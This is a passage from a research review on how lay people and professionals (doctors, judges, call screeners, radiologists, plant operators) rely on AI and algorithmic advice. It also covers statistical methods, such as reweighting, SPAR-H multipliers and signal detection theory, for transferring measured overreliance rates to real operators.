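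The ranked list did worst, even though doctors often list alternatives to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. But the model's first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases with the list and in four or five with the other formats, so the radiologists did not have the same errors to reject in each format. Since they answered in their own words, the HEP could be higher than the acceptance rate.

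Two other studies found that explanations had little effect. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for patients in written cases. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but adding a simple explanation did not increase that influence. How useful the doctors found the explanations did not predict whether the explanations affected their prescriptions. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI and 88.5% with an added explanation, but the gain from the explanation was not statistically significant. Neither result separates right advice from wrong advice.

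The dermatologists' use of citations looks most like the lay pattern. They accepted CORA's advice much more often when they thought its sources supported it, whether the advice was right or wrong. When CORA was right and they were wrong, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) if they thought a source supported it, and in 17 of 50 (34%) if not. When CORA was wrong and they were right, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases (65%) if they thought a source supported CORA's, and in 2 of 25 (8%) if not.

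Chanda and colleagues did not assign supporting citations at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely to think that a source supported it, so the citations may have had a smaller effect than these figures suggest. Still, the doctors had some reason to trust the citations, since CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 66% of the others. When citations are usually reliable, it can be harder to catch the occasional wrong answer that they appear to support.

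Studies of professionals, like those of lay people, broadly find that explanations seldom reduce overreliance on AI advice. This is one of the lay findings more likely to apply to professionals, but the agreement is mostly between studies that found no clear effect, and these may have been too small to detect a real one. An analyst can reasonably decline to lower an operator's error probability when the AI explains its advice, unless a test shows that the particular explanation makes the AI's errors easier to see.

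### Expert quiz players

The participants in *AI, Take the Wheel* were 23 experienced players of quizbowl, a competitive trivia game rather than a profession. They played in nine teams, each with two AI advisers. On questions where teams could use advice, they agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then agreed on a final answer. Besides the 1.7% overreliance mentioned earlier, the paper reports that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AIs.

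Both rates are low partly because of their denominators. The 3.9% is a share of the 998 decisions where the team was wrong at first and at least one AI had the right answer. In 820 of these, the team had no answer or was unsure of the one it had, so it had little to lose by switching. In the 178 where the team was confident in its wrong answer, it missed the opportunity 16.9% of the time.

The 1.7% comes from 11 errors in 666 decisions where the team was right at first. In at least 359 of those decisions, both AIs also had the right answer, so they could not mislead the team. Only 62 decisions had neither AI supporting the team's right answer, and the team gave that answer up in eight of them (12.9%). This is the rate to compare with the dermatologists' 35%. The paper's text links a rate above 10% to the AIs agreeing on a wrong answer, but its detailed breakdown shows no such cases. All 11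 errors occurred when the two AIs disagreed.

The counts are also inconsistent. A first answer can't be both right and wrong, so the two counts should total no more than the study's 1,440 decisions, but 998 and 666 add up to 1,664. The discrepancy is unexplained, so the rates are approximate.

The players may have resisted wrong advice better than the dermatologists because two conflicting AI answers showed them that at least one was wrong, or because teammates could discuss the answer. They also saw how each AI performed from one question to the next, and their share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the tournament. But much as the dermatologists relied on citations, the players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks, which were only a weak sign that the answer was right.

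### Professionals in a test and professionals at work

The quiz players competed in teams for points, which is close to what they usually do. The doctors had their professional knowledge but were not doing their usual work. A wrong answer couldn't harm a patient, and the doctors had no other patients to attend to. They usually worked alone and couldn't examine the patient, order another test or wait to see how the illness developed.

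The type of participant and the setting are separate issues. Replacing an online volunteer with a radiologist in a web-based test changes the participant's expertise. Moving that radiologist to a busy hospital leaves their expertise the same but changes the stakes, workload, available information and colleagues. A web-based trial with professionals can help account for expertise but provides little evidence about the effects of the work setting.

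As in the lay experiments, the AI was often wrong. It erred on 30% of the mammograms after the first ten, in half of the vignettes for the doctors shown flawed recommendations, and on 12.5% of the dermatology questions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

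The error rate could be higher or lower at work than in tests. If real responsibility reduces automation bias, as Dratsch suggests in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, tests may overestimate errors at work. But the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and a doctor with less time might check the AI's advice less.

In the rough model used earlier, overreliance = 1 − c × d, such changes can offset each other. Suppose doctors in a test check 80% of the advice (c) and a check exposes an error half of the time (d). Overreliance is then 60%. At work, access to the patient might raise d to 70%, while a heavy workload lowers c to 50%. Overreliance would then be 65%, almost the same as in the test, even though both c and d had changed considerably. The hospital could lower this rate a great deal by reducing the workload, but it could not learn that from the test result alone.

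Researchers can add parts of the real setting one at a time. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had doctors consult with simulated patients while a voice-based AI assistant offered diagnostic support. As in a clinic, the doctors had to handle the conversation and the advice at the same time. If the same doctors also judged written versions of these cases with the same advice, the difference between the two error rates would measure the effect of the consultation, with expertise held constant.

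## Professionals at work compared with laboratory results

Records of real work reflect conditions that experiments leave out, but they seldom show which advice was wrong. They are easiest to interpret alongside an experiment on a similar task. Researchers can make this comparison for bail courts and a child welfare hotline, and radiologists have read the same mammograms both at work and in an experiment.

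### Lay people predicting misconduct before trial

US judges who decide whether to release a defendant before trial often see a risk assessment, a statistical prediction of whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how lay people use such predictions. They recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The courts had released all the defendants, so the researchers knew what happened next. Of the participants, 250 saw only the profiles and 304 also saw an algorithm's estimate. Everyone earned $2 plus up to $2 for accuracy.

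Green and Chen measured the algorithm's influence much as other studies measure the weight of advice, but they compared the two groups' average estimates instead of two answers from the same person. The influence averaged 0.61.

Participants with the algorithm predicted better than those without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. A second experiment, which Green and Chen describe in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, found the same with 1,156 people judging defendants and 732 judging whether borrowers would repay a loan. Each prediction earned a score of

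1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise.

| Source of the predictions | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Participants shown its estimate | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Participants who answered first, then saw its estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
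| Answering 30% every time (calculated) | 0.781 | 0.806 |

The last row applies the scoring rule to someone who ignores the profiles, given that 32.3% of the defendants and 26.0% of the borrowers had bad outcomes. That person would have outscored the participants who simply saw the algorithm's estimate. The algorithm itself did only slightly better than that person because the outcomes are hard to predict, so a participant had little chance of spotting its errors.

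Green and Chen also report that participants generally failed to rely more on the algorithm's better predictions. However, Green and Chen judged each prediction by its outcome. Suppose the algorithm gives two defendants with identical profiles a 40% risk, and only one of them is rearrested. The prediction scores 0.64 for that defendant and 0.84 for the other, but nobody could have known in advance which prediction deserved more trust. A 40% forecast isn't wrong just because the less likely outcome occurred, so an analyst can't derive an overreliance rate from this result.

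The experiment found some transfer between tasks. Green and Chen tested five ways of displaying the algorithm's estimate, and the improvements over working alone were strongly correlated between the defendant and loan tasks (0.96). Answering before seeing the estimate worked best for both. Learning the outcome after every case worked worst, because participants started to answer 0% or 100% more often. The correlation is imprecise because it rests on only five displays, and it covers only one kind of participant. Still, it suggests that a ranking of displays can carry over to another task even when an error rate can't.

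### Judges using risk scores

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. Judges could already learn whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to post money rose from 31% to about 46%, so judges still rejected the recommendation in more than half of the cases. They could do so by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

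The method of calculating risk had not changed, so new information about defendants can't explain most of the increase. Some judges had probably not consulted the risk levels before the law required it. After allowing for those judges, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision, since nobody can tell whether a defendant in jail would have stayed out of trouble. The threshold from the pump example, F / (F + M), shows how blame could change a decision. If a rearrest hurt the judge four times as much as an unnecessary demand for bail, the judge would demand bail whenever the risk exceeded 20%. If the recommendation halved the harm of a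 rearrest to the judge, the threshold would rise to 33%. The judge would then no longer demand bail from a defendant with a 25% risk, even though the estimated risk had not changed.

Green and Chen's participants earned money for accurate estimates and had no blame to share, so their experiments could not have revealed this effect. It may also influence operators whose written procedures call for following the AI.

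The size of the effect also depends on what researchers count. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), Kentucky's release rate rose by only 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had always complied. Defendants can also leave jail by paying bail, so more lenient bail decisions may not increase releases by the same amount.

Judges in Virginia used a different tool when sentencing people for nonviolent crimes. It recommended alternatives to jail or prison for low-risk offenders. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that fewer than half of these offenders received one. The recommendation still had an effect, as offenders whose scores just qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it. The judges' use of the scores also seemed to decline over the years, which a 20-minute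 experiment could not detect.

Many of the Virginia judges' departures from the tool were probably not mistakes. The judges were lenient to young offenders despite high risk scores, following a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) write that such systematic departures suggest judges had other objectives. An analyst who counted every rejected recommendation as underreliance would count this leniency as human error. Operators can have other objectives too, such as keeping a larger safety margin when an AI recommends the cheapest way to run a plant.

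Bail is a cleaner test because the law gives judges a narrower goal. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk of misconduct. The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They had to estimate some of the algorithm's results because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use the results of more lenient judges to make these estimates.

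On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The algorithm influenced both judges and lay participants, but neither group followed it completely, and both usually lost accuracy by departing from it. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) defends crowdsourced studies on roughly these grounds, arguing that they can reveal general patterns even though the participants make predictions rather than decisions.

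The percentages are much harder to compare. In the first online experiment, 64% of the participants who saw the algorithm's estimates scored below the algorithm, compared with 90% of the judges. This difference doesn't show that judges are worse at overriding algorithms, because each participant made only 25 predictions, so many could beat the algorithm by luck, while the judges averaged about 610 cases each. Participants also departed from the algorithm's estimate in 59% of their predictions, over three times the judges' override rate, but they could do so by choosing any of ten other values. A judge could override the algorithm only by reversing a recommendation to release or detain.

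The two online experiments, run by the same researchers on nearly the same task, agreed on the direction of the racial difference but not on its size. In the first, estimates higher than participants' own had an average influence of 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones, a ratio of 1.3. In the second, among participants who simply saw the estimate, the figures were 0.50 and 0.12, a ratio of 4.2.

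In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024) found that recommendations increased lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. This gap resembles the bias in the online experiments but is probably not evidence of the same mechanism. Most of it arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, not because individual judges treated the two groups differently. The recommendations were also for leniency, and the first online experiment found no racial difference when the algorithm's estimate was lower than people's own.

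### Call screeners and faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners at a child welfare hotline decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A computer system calculates risk scores for every child in the report and shows the screener the highest one. For the highest-risk cases, a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the system after a software fault had caused it to show some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

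The software miscalculated inputs about families' earlier contact with child welfare services. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that screeners could see the correct information in the county's data systems. They had also heard what the caller said, which was information the algorithm did not have.

The screeners may not have noticed the software's fault. If they based their decisions largely on the call and the family's record, those decisions would agree with correct scores more often than with faulty ones. The HEP is the same whether a screener detects the fault or reaches the right decision while paying little attention to the score. But the difference matters for predicting how screeners will perform later, because one who comes to trust the score and stops reading the record would lose this protection against faulty scores.

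Green and Chen's participants lacked this protection because they had no file to open or call to remember. Their profiles contained the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender, which the researchers had left out of the algorithm. Most online tasks have the same limitation, since researchers usually build them from the dataset that trained the algorithm. As with the hotel reviews and the used cars, the missing information may make overreliance higher than it would be among operators who can take their own measurements.

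Extra information helps a professional catch an AI's error only if it doesn't share that error. The county's records were right and the software's calculation from them was wrong, so screeners could use the records to catch the mistake. If the records had been wrong, a screener could have caught the error only from the call. Similarly, a control-room operator can't detect a faulty sensor by checking an AI's warning against a gauge that depends on the same sensor.

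People can also use extra information badly. The bail judges had facts that the algorithm did not use, and most of them made worse decisions than it did. Angelova and colleagues found that the less successful judges gave too much weight to weak evidence, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, these judges also detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources.

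The successful and unsuccessful judges had similar years of experience, so an analyst would learn more by asking what an operator can check independently of the AI and whether the operator has learned which checks are worth making.

### The same radiologists at work and in an experiment

*The "Laboratory" Effect* (Gur and colleagues, 2008) compared the same radiologists in the clinic and in an experiment, whereas the bail and child welfare comparisons change both the people and the setting. Nine experienced radiologists read a set of mammograms that included some they had previously read in the clinic. The set contained more cancers than a normal day's screening would. The researchers compared the radiologists' decisions to call women back for further tests with the original decisions in the clinic.

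On average, the radiologists performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory (p = 0.035), and they differed less from one another (p < 0.01). No AI was advising them, so the study provides no direct evidence about overreliance. Still, an error rate measured among professionals in a laboratory may not apply to their work, because the laboratory can make them look less accurate and more varied than they are at work.

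Analysts usually give a human error probability (HEP) with a range that partly reflects how much operators differ. A range taken from an experiment may be too wide for the same people at work.

This result does not justify lowering every experimental error rate for professionals, because the study's measure of performance combined two errors, missing a cancer and calling back a healthy woman. A change of setting can reduce one and increase the other, and research on rare targets suggests that this often happens.

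### When the thing to find is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. People who seldom find a target become more reluctant to report one, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms.

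The volunteers had no professional training in search, and a trained screener might have learned to resist the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners*, tested 125 new US airport security officers as part of their final evaluation after training. The officers searched simulated bags and found a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. Because the officers were new to the job, the test does not show whether years of practice would have helped.

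In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested experienced radiologists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers.

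Like the lay volunteers, both professions missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but the size of the lay effect did not carry over. The lay miss rate was about 4.3 times as high when targets were rare (30% against 7%). Multiplying the radiologists' 12% miss rate by 4.3 predicts that they would miss 51% of cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. The clinic figure is imprecise because it is based on only 50 cancers. If each was read once, 15 were missed, and a rough 95% interval runs from 19% to 44%, which still excludes 51%. The tasks also differed in many ways besides the participants, so expertise may not explain the smaller ratio.

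The radiologists in this study missed more cancers at work than in the test session, while those in Gur and colleagues' study performed better at work. Both results can be right, because when cancer is rare, radiologists are more cautious about calling women back, so they miss more cancers but send fewer healthy women for an unnecessary test. A measure that counts both errors can then improve even as misses increase. An analyst adjusting a laboratory rate for the workplace therefore needs to know which error the rate counts. Lowering a miss rate on the grounds that professionals do better in the clinic could move it in the wrong direction.

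### When AI errors are rare

An operator who supervises an AI system is also looking for something rare: cases where the AI is wrong. If the prevalence effect applies to missed AI errors as it does to missed cancers, experiments in which the AI is often wrong would underestimate how often people fail to notice wrong advice at work.

A good AI makes some of the errors it leaves behind especially rare. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 1% of pumps have a fault, and that the AI flags 95% of faulty pumps and 2% of healthy ones. In 100,000 inspections:

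| | Faulty pumps | Healthy pumps | Share of the AI's verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reports a fault | 950 | 1,980 | 68% |
| AI reports no fault | 50 | 97,020 | 0.05% |

Without the AI, an operator would find a fault in one pump out of 100. Among the pumps that the AI reports as healthy, only about one in 1,940 is faulty. An operator who double-checks those pumps is looking for much rarer faults, and will probably miss a larger share of them. The operator also sees two false alarms for every real fault, and so has plenty of practice at rejecting them.

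The same system can therefore make errors of omission more likely while constantly reminding operators to avoid errors of commission. An experiment in which the AI is wrong in 25% of cases of both kinds would show people far too many missed faults and too few false alarms. The overreliance rate it measured would probably be too low for this pump system's reports of no fault, and could be too high for its reports of a fault.

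The prevalence effect is only indirect evidence about AI advice, because people in the search experiments looked for an object, while an operator checking advice has to compare it with other evidence. An operator may also stop looking altogether when the AI reports no fault, which would produce more misses than reluctance to report a fault.

Older research on conventional automation comes closer to a direct test. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems*, varied an automated system's reliability and measured how well people noticed its failures. People monitored the system less well when it was more reliable, and those who trusted it more tended to monitor it less well. This effect is in the same direction as the prevalence effect, but participants were watching for failures rather than deciding whether to accept a recommendation.

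Researchers could measure how the rarity of errors affects overreliance on AI advice by adapting Evans and colleagues' design. They would plant wrong recommendations in operators' normal work, keeping errors rare, then give the same operators the same recommendations in a session where errors were common. The ratio of the two overreliance rates would show how much rarity matters for those people and that task. Planting fifty errors at a rate of one in 500 would require 25,000 decisions, which is a few months' work for a busy screening service but impractical for a control room that rarely needs advice.

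Planting errors in real work is also dangerous unless someone can stop the operator from acting on them. Airport security partly solves this with software that adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells the screener immediately afterwards that the weapon was not real. A similar system for AI advice could reveal each planted error before the operator acted on it. Each message would also remind the operator that the AI can be wrong, so the measured rate would apply best to workplaces that kept the system running.

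## Methods for adjusting an error rate to another population

Few employers will let researchers plant wrong AI advice in operators' normal work, so an analyst will usually have to adjust an error rate measured in other people or in another setting. Statisticians, safety engineers and psychologists have developed methods that might help, but each requires at least some information about operators.

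### Reweighting the sample

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when a result from one population holds in another. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and average these results according to New York's mix of ages:

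P*(y | do(x)) = sum over z of P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)

The asterisk marks the target population, here New York. The outcome is y, age is z, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned treatment x instead of observing who chose it. P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in the trial among people of age z, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

For AI advice, x could be a wrong recommendation, y its acceptance, and z a person's knowledge of the field. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that lay participants with little knowledge accept 70% of wrong advice and those with good knowledge accept 40%. If 90% of the target population has good knowledge, the formula gives

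0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.43

Some volunteers in the used-car experiment knew a lot about cars, so an analyst could use this method to predict how experienced car buyers would behave. The method fails for licensed operators. If z is operator training, every operator has it and no lay participant does. The formula then multiplies the rate for untrained people by zero and the rate for trained people by one, but nobody has measured the second rate.

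Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, uses the term "overlap violation" for cases where some people in the target population had no chance of being in the experiment. Her example is a trial of cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda, which raised vocational training by 337 hours. Reweighting the participants to resemble the region's population reduced the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the trial had completed an application and passed a screening, so the trial contained no information about people who would never have applied, and collecting more data on the participants can't provide it.

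Huang instead examines how wrong the estimate could be, given the share of the target population missing from the study and how differently those people might respond. The same reasoning gives limits for an overreliance rate. If the 43% above applied to 90% of a workforce and nothing were known about the other 10%, the overall rate would be between 39% and 49%. When the whole workforce is missing, as licensed operators are from lay studies, the limits are 0% and 100%.

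An analyst might try to work around the gap by matching the groups on something measured in both, such as a score on a knowledge test. Pearl and Bareinboim show how this can go wrong with a second example, which uses language skill as a proxy for age. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker and a Los Angeles resident with the same skill will tend to differ in age, and so may respond differently to the treatment. Similarly, a volunteer who has read about pumps could get the same test score as an operator who has spent years repairing them, though perhaps only the operator would know what a failing pump sounds like.

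Matching on the time people spend checking advice has a different problem, because the display can change how long they check. The analyst would need to know how long operators check with that display, not how long they usually check.

### Differences that change together

Some differences between lay studies and professional work, such as the stakes or how often the AI is wrong, are also the same for everyone in a study. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) addresses this problem in predicting the effect of small loans in Bosnia from experiments in six other countries, which differ in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the model has nine country-level terms. Surveying more households in each country would make each country's average more precise without adding a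 comparison. Similarly, recruiting thousands more online volunteers would make the lay error rate more precise but wouldn't show how holding a licence affects it.

One method is to calculate the range of answers that fit both the data and some stated assumptions. In a made-up example, lay participants accept 60% of wrong advice in an online test, and operators accept 30% at work. Expertise and setting together lower the rate by 30 percentage points, but the two rates don't show how much is due to each. An analyst who wants the rate for operators in the online test could assume that neither difference changes the rate by more than 40 points. At one extreme, expertise lowers the rate by 40 points and the work setting raises it by 10. At the other, expertise raises it by 10 points and the work setting lowers it by 40. The operators' rate in the online test would therefore be between 20% and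 70%.

If the analyst also assumes that expertise never increases overreliance, the range becomes 20% to 60%. Boyarsky and colleagues recommend adding such assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the range, so readers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on. The calculation also assumes that the effects of expertise and setting are additive, which the framework does not test.

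Boyarsky and colleagues use two terms from Egami and Hartman. X-validity concerns differences in the mix of people, and C-validity concerns differences in context. For either kind of difference, an analyst can try to transfer the size of an effect or only its sign, which requires much weaker assumptions. For example, if a display raises overreliance by eight points among volunteers and two among operators, only the sign transfers.

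Researchers can test whether an effect's direction holds more widely by varying the participants, tasks, displays and settings, and counting how often the effect goes in the same direction. Five experiments that all used volunteers would still not show whether it holds for operators. The Dutch civil servants described earlier showed the opposite pattern to citizens for teachers' names, so even the direction of an effect can differ between populations.

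Knowing only whether a difference between two populations raises or lowers an error rate can be enough to put a limit on that rate. If expertise lowers overreliance and everything else stays the same, the lay rate is an upper limit for operators. But an analyst can't assume that expertise lowers error rates on every task, since nuclear operators using the simplified Rancor simulator made more errors than students when moving between procedure steps.

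### Multipliers for experience and stress

For decades, safety engineers have adjusted error probabilities for experience and stress. In SPAR-H, a method for nuclear plants, the analyst first decides whether a task is diagnosis, action or both. The default error probability is 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst then rates eight performance shaping factors, including experience, stress and the quality of procedures, and multiplies the default by the multiplier assigned to each rating. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adds steps to account for dependence between errors and to set a minimum error probability.

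Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace where these numbers came from. Most go back to an older method, THERP. The 0.01 is its estimate for a control-room crew that has 30 minutes to diagnose an abnormal event. The 0.001 matches the estimate in a 1975 reactor safety study for operating a switch by mistake. The first version of SPAR-H, from 1995, had these multipliers for experience and training:

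| | Poor training | Good training |
|---|---|---|
| Low experience | 10 | 1 |
| High experience | 5 | 0.5 |

SPAR-H's developers adapted its multipliers from THERP's adjustments for stress. In THERP, high stress can multiply the error probability of an action by five for skilled workers and by ten for novices, while very low stress affects both groups equally. The benefit of experience therefore depends on stress, but SPAR-H gives experience and stress separate multipliers. For some factors, THERP had no suitable values. The developers gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 because they judged it to be about as harmful as poor training or missing procedures. Later versions added more multipliers below 1 for favourable conditions. These multipliers came from expert judgement and had no direct link to data.

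Boring and Blackman warn that the factors may not be independent and that their effects may not multiply. For example, complex emergencies tend to be stressful, so multiplying by the factors for both complexity and stress may partly count the same problem twice. The NRC has since collected a much larger set of data on such factors, from nuclear and other work.

HEART, a European method, also multiplies a basic error probability but lets the analyst scale each multiplier. If a condition can at most triple the error probability and the analyst considers it half present, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 2.

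Analysts designed these multipliers for errors that are rare under normal conditions. Multiplying a default probability of 0.01 by 10 gives 0.1, but multiplying an overreliance rate of 56.2% by 10 gives 5.62, which is impossible for a probability. An overreliance rate is high partly because it counts only cases in which the AI was wrong, whereas the SPAR-H defaults describe ordinary tasks. In addition, the lowest rating for experience and training describes a poorly prepared plant worker, not an online volunteer.

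### Dividing a lay rate by a student-to-operator ratio

Dividing a high rate at least keeps it below 1. For example, if lay participants accepted 50% of wrong advice, an analyst could divide that rate by the ratio of student errors to operator errors in the nuclear simulators described earlier. This only illustrates the method, because the students in the simulators were studying nuclear engineering and received no AI advice.

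| Source of the ratio | Students' errors relative to operators' | Estimate from dividing the probability | Estimate from dividing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, Rancor simulator | 1.46 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All tasks, CNS simulator | 3.18 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Identifying the state of the plant, CNS simulator | 19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Dividing the probability by each of the three ratios gives estimates that differ by a factor of 13, even though the ratios come from the same research programme. The ratio for moving between procedure steps on Rancor is about 0.59, which would raise the estimate to 0.84.

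The task with the ratio of 19 is the most similar to judging an AI's diagnosis, but its ratio is also the least reliable. Park and colleagues recorded nine student errors in 30 opportunities and no operator errors in 30. Dividing by zero would make the ratio infinite, so they used a statistical adjustment equivalent to adding half an error and half a success to each group:

students: 9.5 / 31 = 0.306

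operators: 0.5 / 31 = 0.0161

The operators' rate comes entirely from the added half error. Another common adjustment adds one error and one success, which gives rates of 10/32 for students and 1/32 for operators. This lowers the ratio from 19 to 10 and raises the estimate of overreliance from 0.03 to 0.05. Park and colleagues give a 90% range of about 0.00007 to 0.06 for the operators' rate, so the data are compatible with a wide range of ratios.

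The last column of the table divides the odds of accepting wrong advice instead of the probability. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rate of 50% has odds of 1. Dividing those odds by 3.18 gives 0.314, which is a probability of 0.314/1.314, or 24%. For the task in the last row, the ratio of the students' odds to the operators' is about 27, compared with about 19 for the ratio of their probabilities, because the students' errors were common.

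As with the odds ratios for automation described earlier, the two methods differ little when errors are rare. When errors are common, dividing probabilities can give contradictory results. Suppose a group accepts 90% of wrong advice and rejects 10%. If operators are half as likely to accept it, their overreliance is 45%, but if they are twice as likely to reject it, their overreliance is 80%. Halving the odds of acceptance and doubling the odds of rejection both give 82%.

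SPAR-H has a correction that works in the same way. When three or more factors are unfavourable, the analyst replaces simple multiplication with

HEP = N × M / (N × (M − 1) + 1)

where N is the default probability and M is the product of the multipliers. With N = 0.01 and M = 250, simple multiplication gives 2.5 and the corrected formula gives 0.72. Multiplying the odds by M gives exactly the same result. Odds keep the answer between 0 and 1, but no experiment has shown that expertise divides the odds of overreliance by a constant.

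### Telling right advice from wrong

A ratio treats overreliance as a single quantity, but people can accept wrong advice because they can't recognise it or because they tend to accept advice in general. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that each piece of advice seems more or less plausible to a person, who accepts it if its plausibility is above some threshold. Right advice seems more plausible on average, but some wrong advice seems more plausible than some right advice. In the standard version, the plausibility of right and wrong advice follows two bell curves of equal width.

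Let z(p) be the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Then

sensitivity = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

readiness = the average of the same two values

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong, and readiness is the general tendency to accept advice. Readiness is zero for someone who is as likely to accept wrong advice as to reject right advice. Suppose lay participants accept 85% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice. Their sensitivity is 1.036 − 0.253 = 0.78, and their readiness is 0.64.

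Suppose that operators have a sensitivity of 1.8. Their overreliance rate still depends on their readiness:

| | Sensitivity | Readiness | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 0.78 | 0.64 | 60% | 15% |
| Operators, same readiness | 1.8 | 0.64 | 40% | 6% |
| Operators, neutral readiness | 1.8 | 0 | 18% | 18% |
| Operators, greater readiness | 1.8 | 1.15 | 60% | 2% |

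An analyst therefore cannot set operators' overreliance rate just by knowing that they are more expert. In the last row, operators recognise errors much better than lay participants but accept just as many, because they are also more willing to accept advice.

In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, radiologists were much better than internal and emergency medicine doctors at telling right advice from wrong, but the two groups were about equally ready to accept advice in general. If every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice counts as acceptance, the radiologists had a sensitivity of about 1.3 and a readiness of 0.6, while the other doctors had a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a readiness of 0.5. These figures are approximate because the doctors could choose among several diagnoses and the calculation pools easy X-rays with hard ones.

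Operators' unaided accuracy can help an analyst estimate their sensitivity. With only two possible answers, deciding whether the AI is right is the same problem as choosing between the answers. If people don't favour either answer, a sensitivity of 0.78 corresponds to being right about 65% of the time without the AI, and 1.8 to about 82%. This conversion assumes that the AI's errors fall on cases of ordinary difficulty. The endoscopists in the Barrett's study were right about 70% of the time on their own, but less than half the time on the cases where the AI was wrong. An estimate from overall accuracy may therefore overstate sensitivity.

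Readiness is harder to transfer, because it can change with the AI's error rate and the cost of each error. For someone who wants to minimise expected losses, the best readiness is

ln[(P(AI right) × loss from rejecting right advice) / (P(AI wrong) × loss from accepting wrong advice)] / sensitivity

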